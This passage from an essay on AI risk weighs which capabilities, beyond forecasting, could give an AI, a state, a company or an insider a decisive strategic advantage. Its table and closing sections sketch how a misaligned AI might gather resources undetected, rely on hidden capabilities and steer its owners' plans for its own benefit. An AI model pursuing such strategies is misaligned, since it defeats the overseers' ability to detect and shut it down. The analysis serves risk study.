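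### Advantages that do not rest on forecasting

Strategic planning is only one of the "superpowers" on Bostrom's list. *Superintelligence 8* also mentions improving one's own intelligence, social manipulation, hacking and technology research, and notes that an AI with strong research skills could use them to acquire the skills it lacks. An AI might be no better than a good human team at predicting elections and still be dangerous through one of the following:

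- **Speed.** A system that finds and exploits a weakness in minutes can act before its opponents have met to discuss it. It needs to foresee only what they will do in that time.
- **Copies.** OpenAI's 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is equivalent to about a century of continuous work by one agent. No human research team can expand that quickly.
- **Research.** A new weapon or defence can change the balance of power even if its inventor cannot predict how a war would unfold.
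- **Hacking.** An attacker can test software on its own computers before using an exploit, so it gets the quick feedback that political strategy lacks.
- **Persuasion.** An AI can talk to millions of people separately and learn which arguments work.

Barak and Edelman are less worried by this list. They regard hacking, research and economic production as work for engineers and scientists, and see no reason why an AI that excels at it would end up leading a company or a country. This is a good answer to the claim that the best engineer will be put in charge, but a weaker one to the claim that someone with far better weapons could take charge by force. They are also sceptical about manipulation, since even a clever adult struggles to talk a child out of a toy. But they wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model, and AI has since proved much better than professional canvassers at raising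 donations.

Pimpale lists seven specific pathways to a decisive strategic advantage, including a disarming nuclear strike, drone swarms, biological weapons, cyberattacks and the capture of industry. Forecasting isn't among them. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories producing millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones, and says a decisive military advantage wouldn't need "godlike" advances.

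Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* describes an even more ordinary route, in which the country that leads in AI attacks no one and simply grows faster until its economy is far larger than the others. If it started with a quarter of the world's output and grew by 30% a year while the rest grew by 3%, it would overtake all other countries combined in less than five years. The post deliberately doesn't consider whether other countries would intervene to stop it.

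An actor with overwhelming production or weapons could make many poor forecasts and still win, so weak foresight does not rule out a decisive strategic advantage. Strong foresight is not enough to establish one, because a forecaster without resources, authority or exclusive access may only be able to tell others what is coming. Most routes to such an advantage do require some foresight, for example to choose which technology to develop and to judge whether a victim could retaliate. The amount required varies greatly, and a large material lead reduces it by leaving more room for error.

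### An AI acting for itself, and people using one

The same forecasting system would be worth different amounts to different holders, because they start with different resources and face different opponents.

| Holder | Main strengths | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| An AI acting for itself | Speed, copies, no need to explain its plans to anyone | No legal authority or army; people may shut it down if they discover its aims |
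| A state | Armed forces, taxes, secret intelligence, legal authority | Nuclear deterrence, sabotage or attack by rivals, limits at home |
| A company | Early access to the best systems, skilled staff | No army, and a government that can regulate or seize it |
| A rogue insider | Direct access to a powerful system | Perhaps only hours or days before others notice |

An AI acting for itself would need not only intelligence but also long-term goals that conflict with those of its owners. Barak and Edelman doubt that training on short tasks would reliably produce such goals. The AI would also have to gather resources without being detected. Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that work when everyone knows about them, such as a nuclear arsenal, from those that work only while they are secret, such as a hidden drone swarm. An AI or a company would mostly depend on the secret kind, which it could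 not use as a threat without revealing it.

A state can threaten its rivals openly, but they can also see the danger coming. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions Aschenbrenner's assumption that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war. Better forecasting could make such a war more likely if it convinced China that it would soon be too late to act. The paper also warns that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. A small group inside the state would then hold the decisive advantage, and the public would be among those it dominated.

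States and companies also have to take their AI's advice to benefit from it. Alexander notes that governments already keep policies that almost no expert supports, and he doubts that one more expert, even an artificial one, would change this. But an organisation that follows every recommendation without understanding it has given much of its power to the AI.

A good forecasting record does not make it safe for a government to follow an AI's plans. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that we can score predictions against reality, but no similar test shows whether an AI is steering towards the outcome its owners want. Years of accurate forecasts would give a government good reason to believe an AI's probabilities, but much weaker evidence that the AI had chosen its plan to benefit the government rather than itself.
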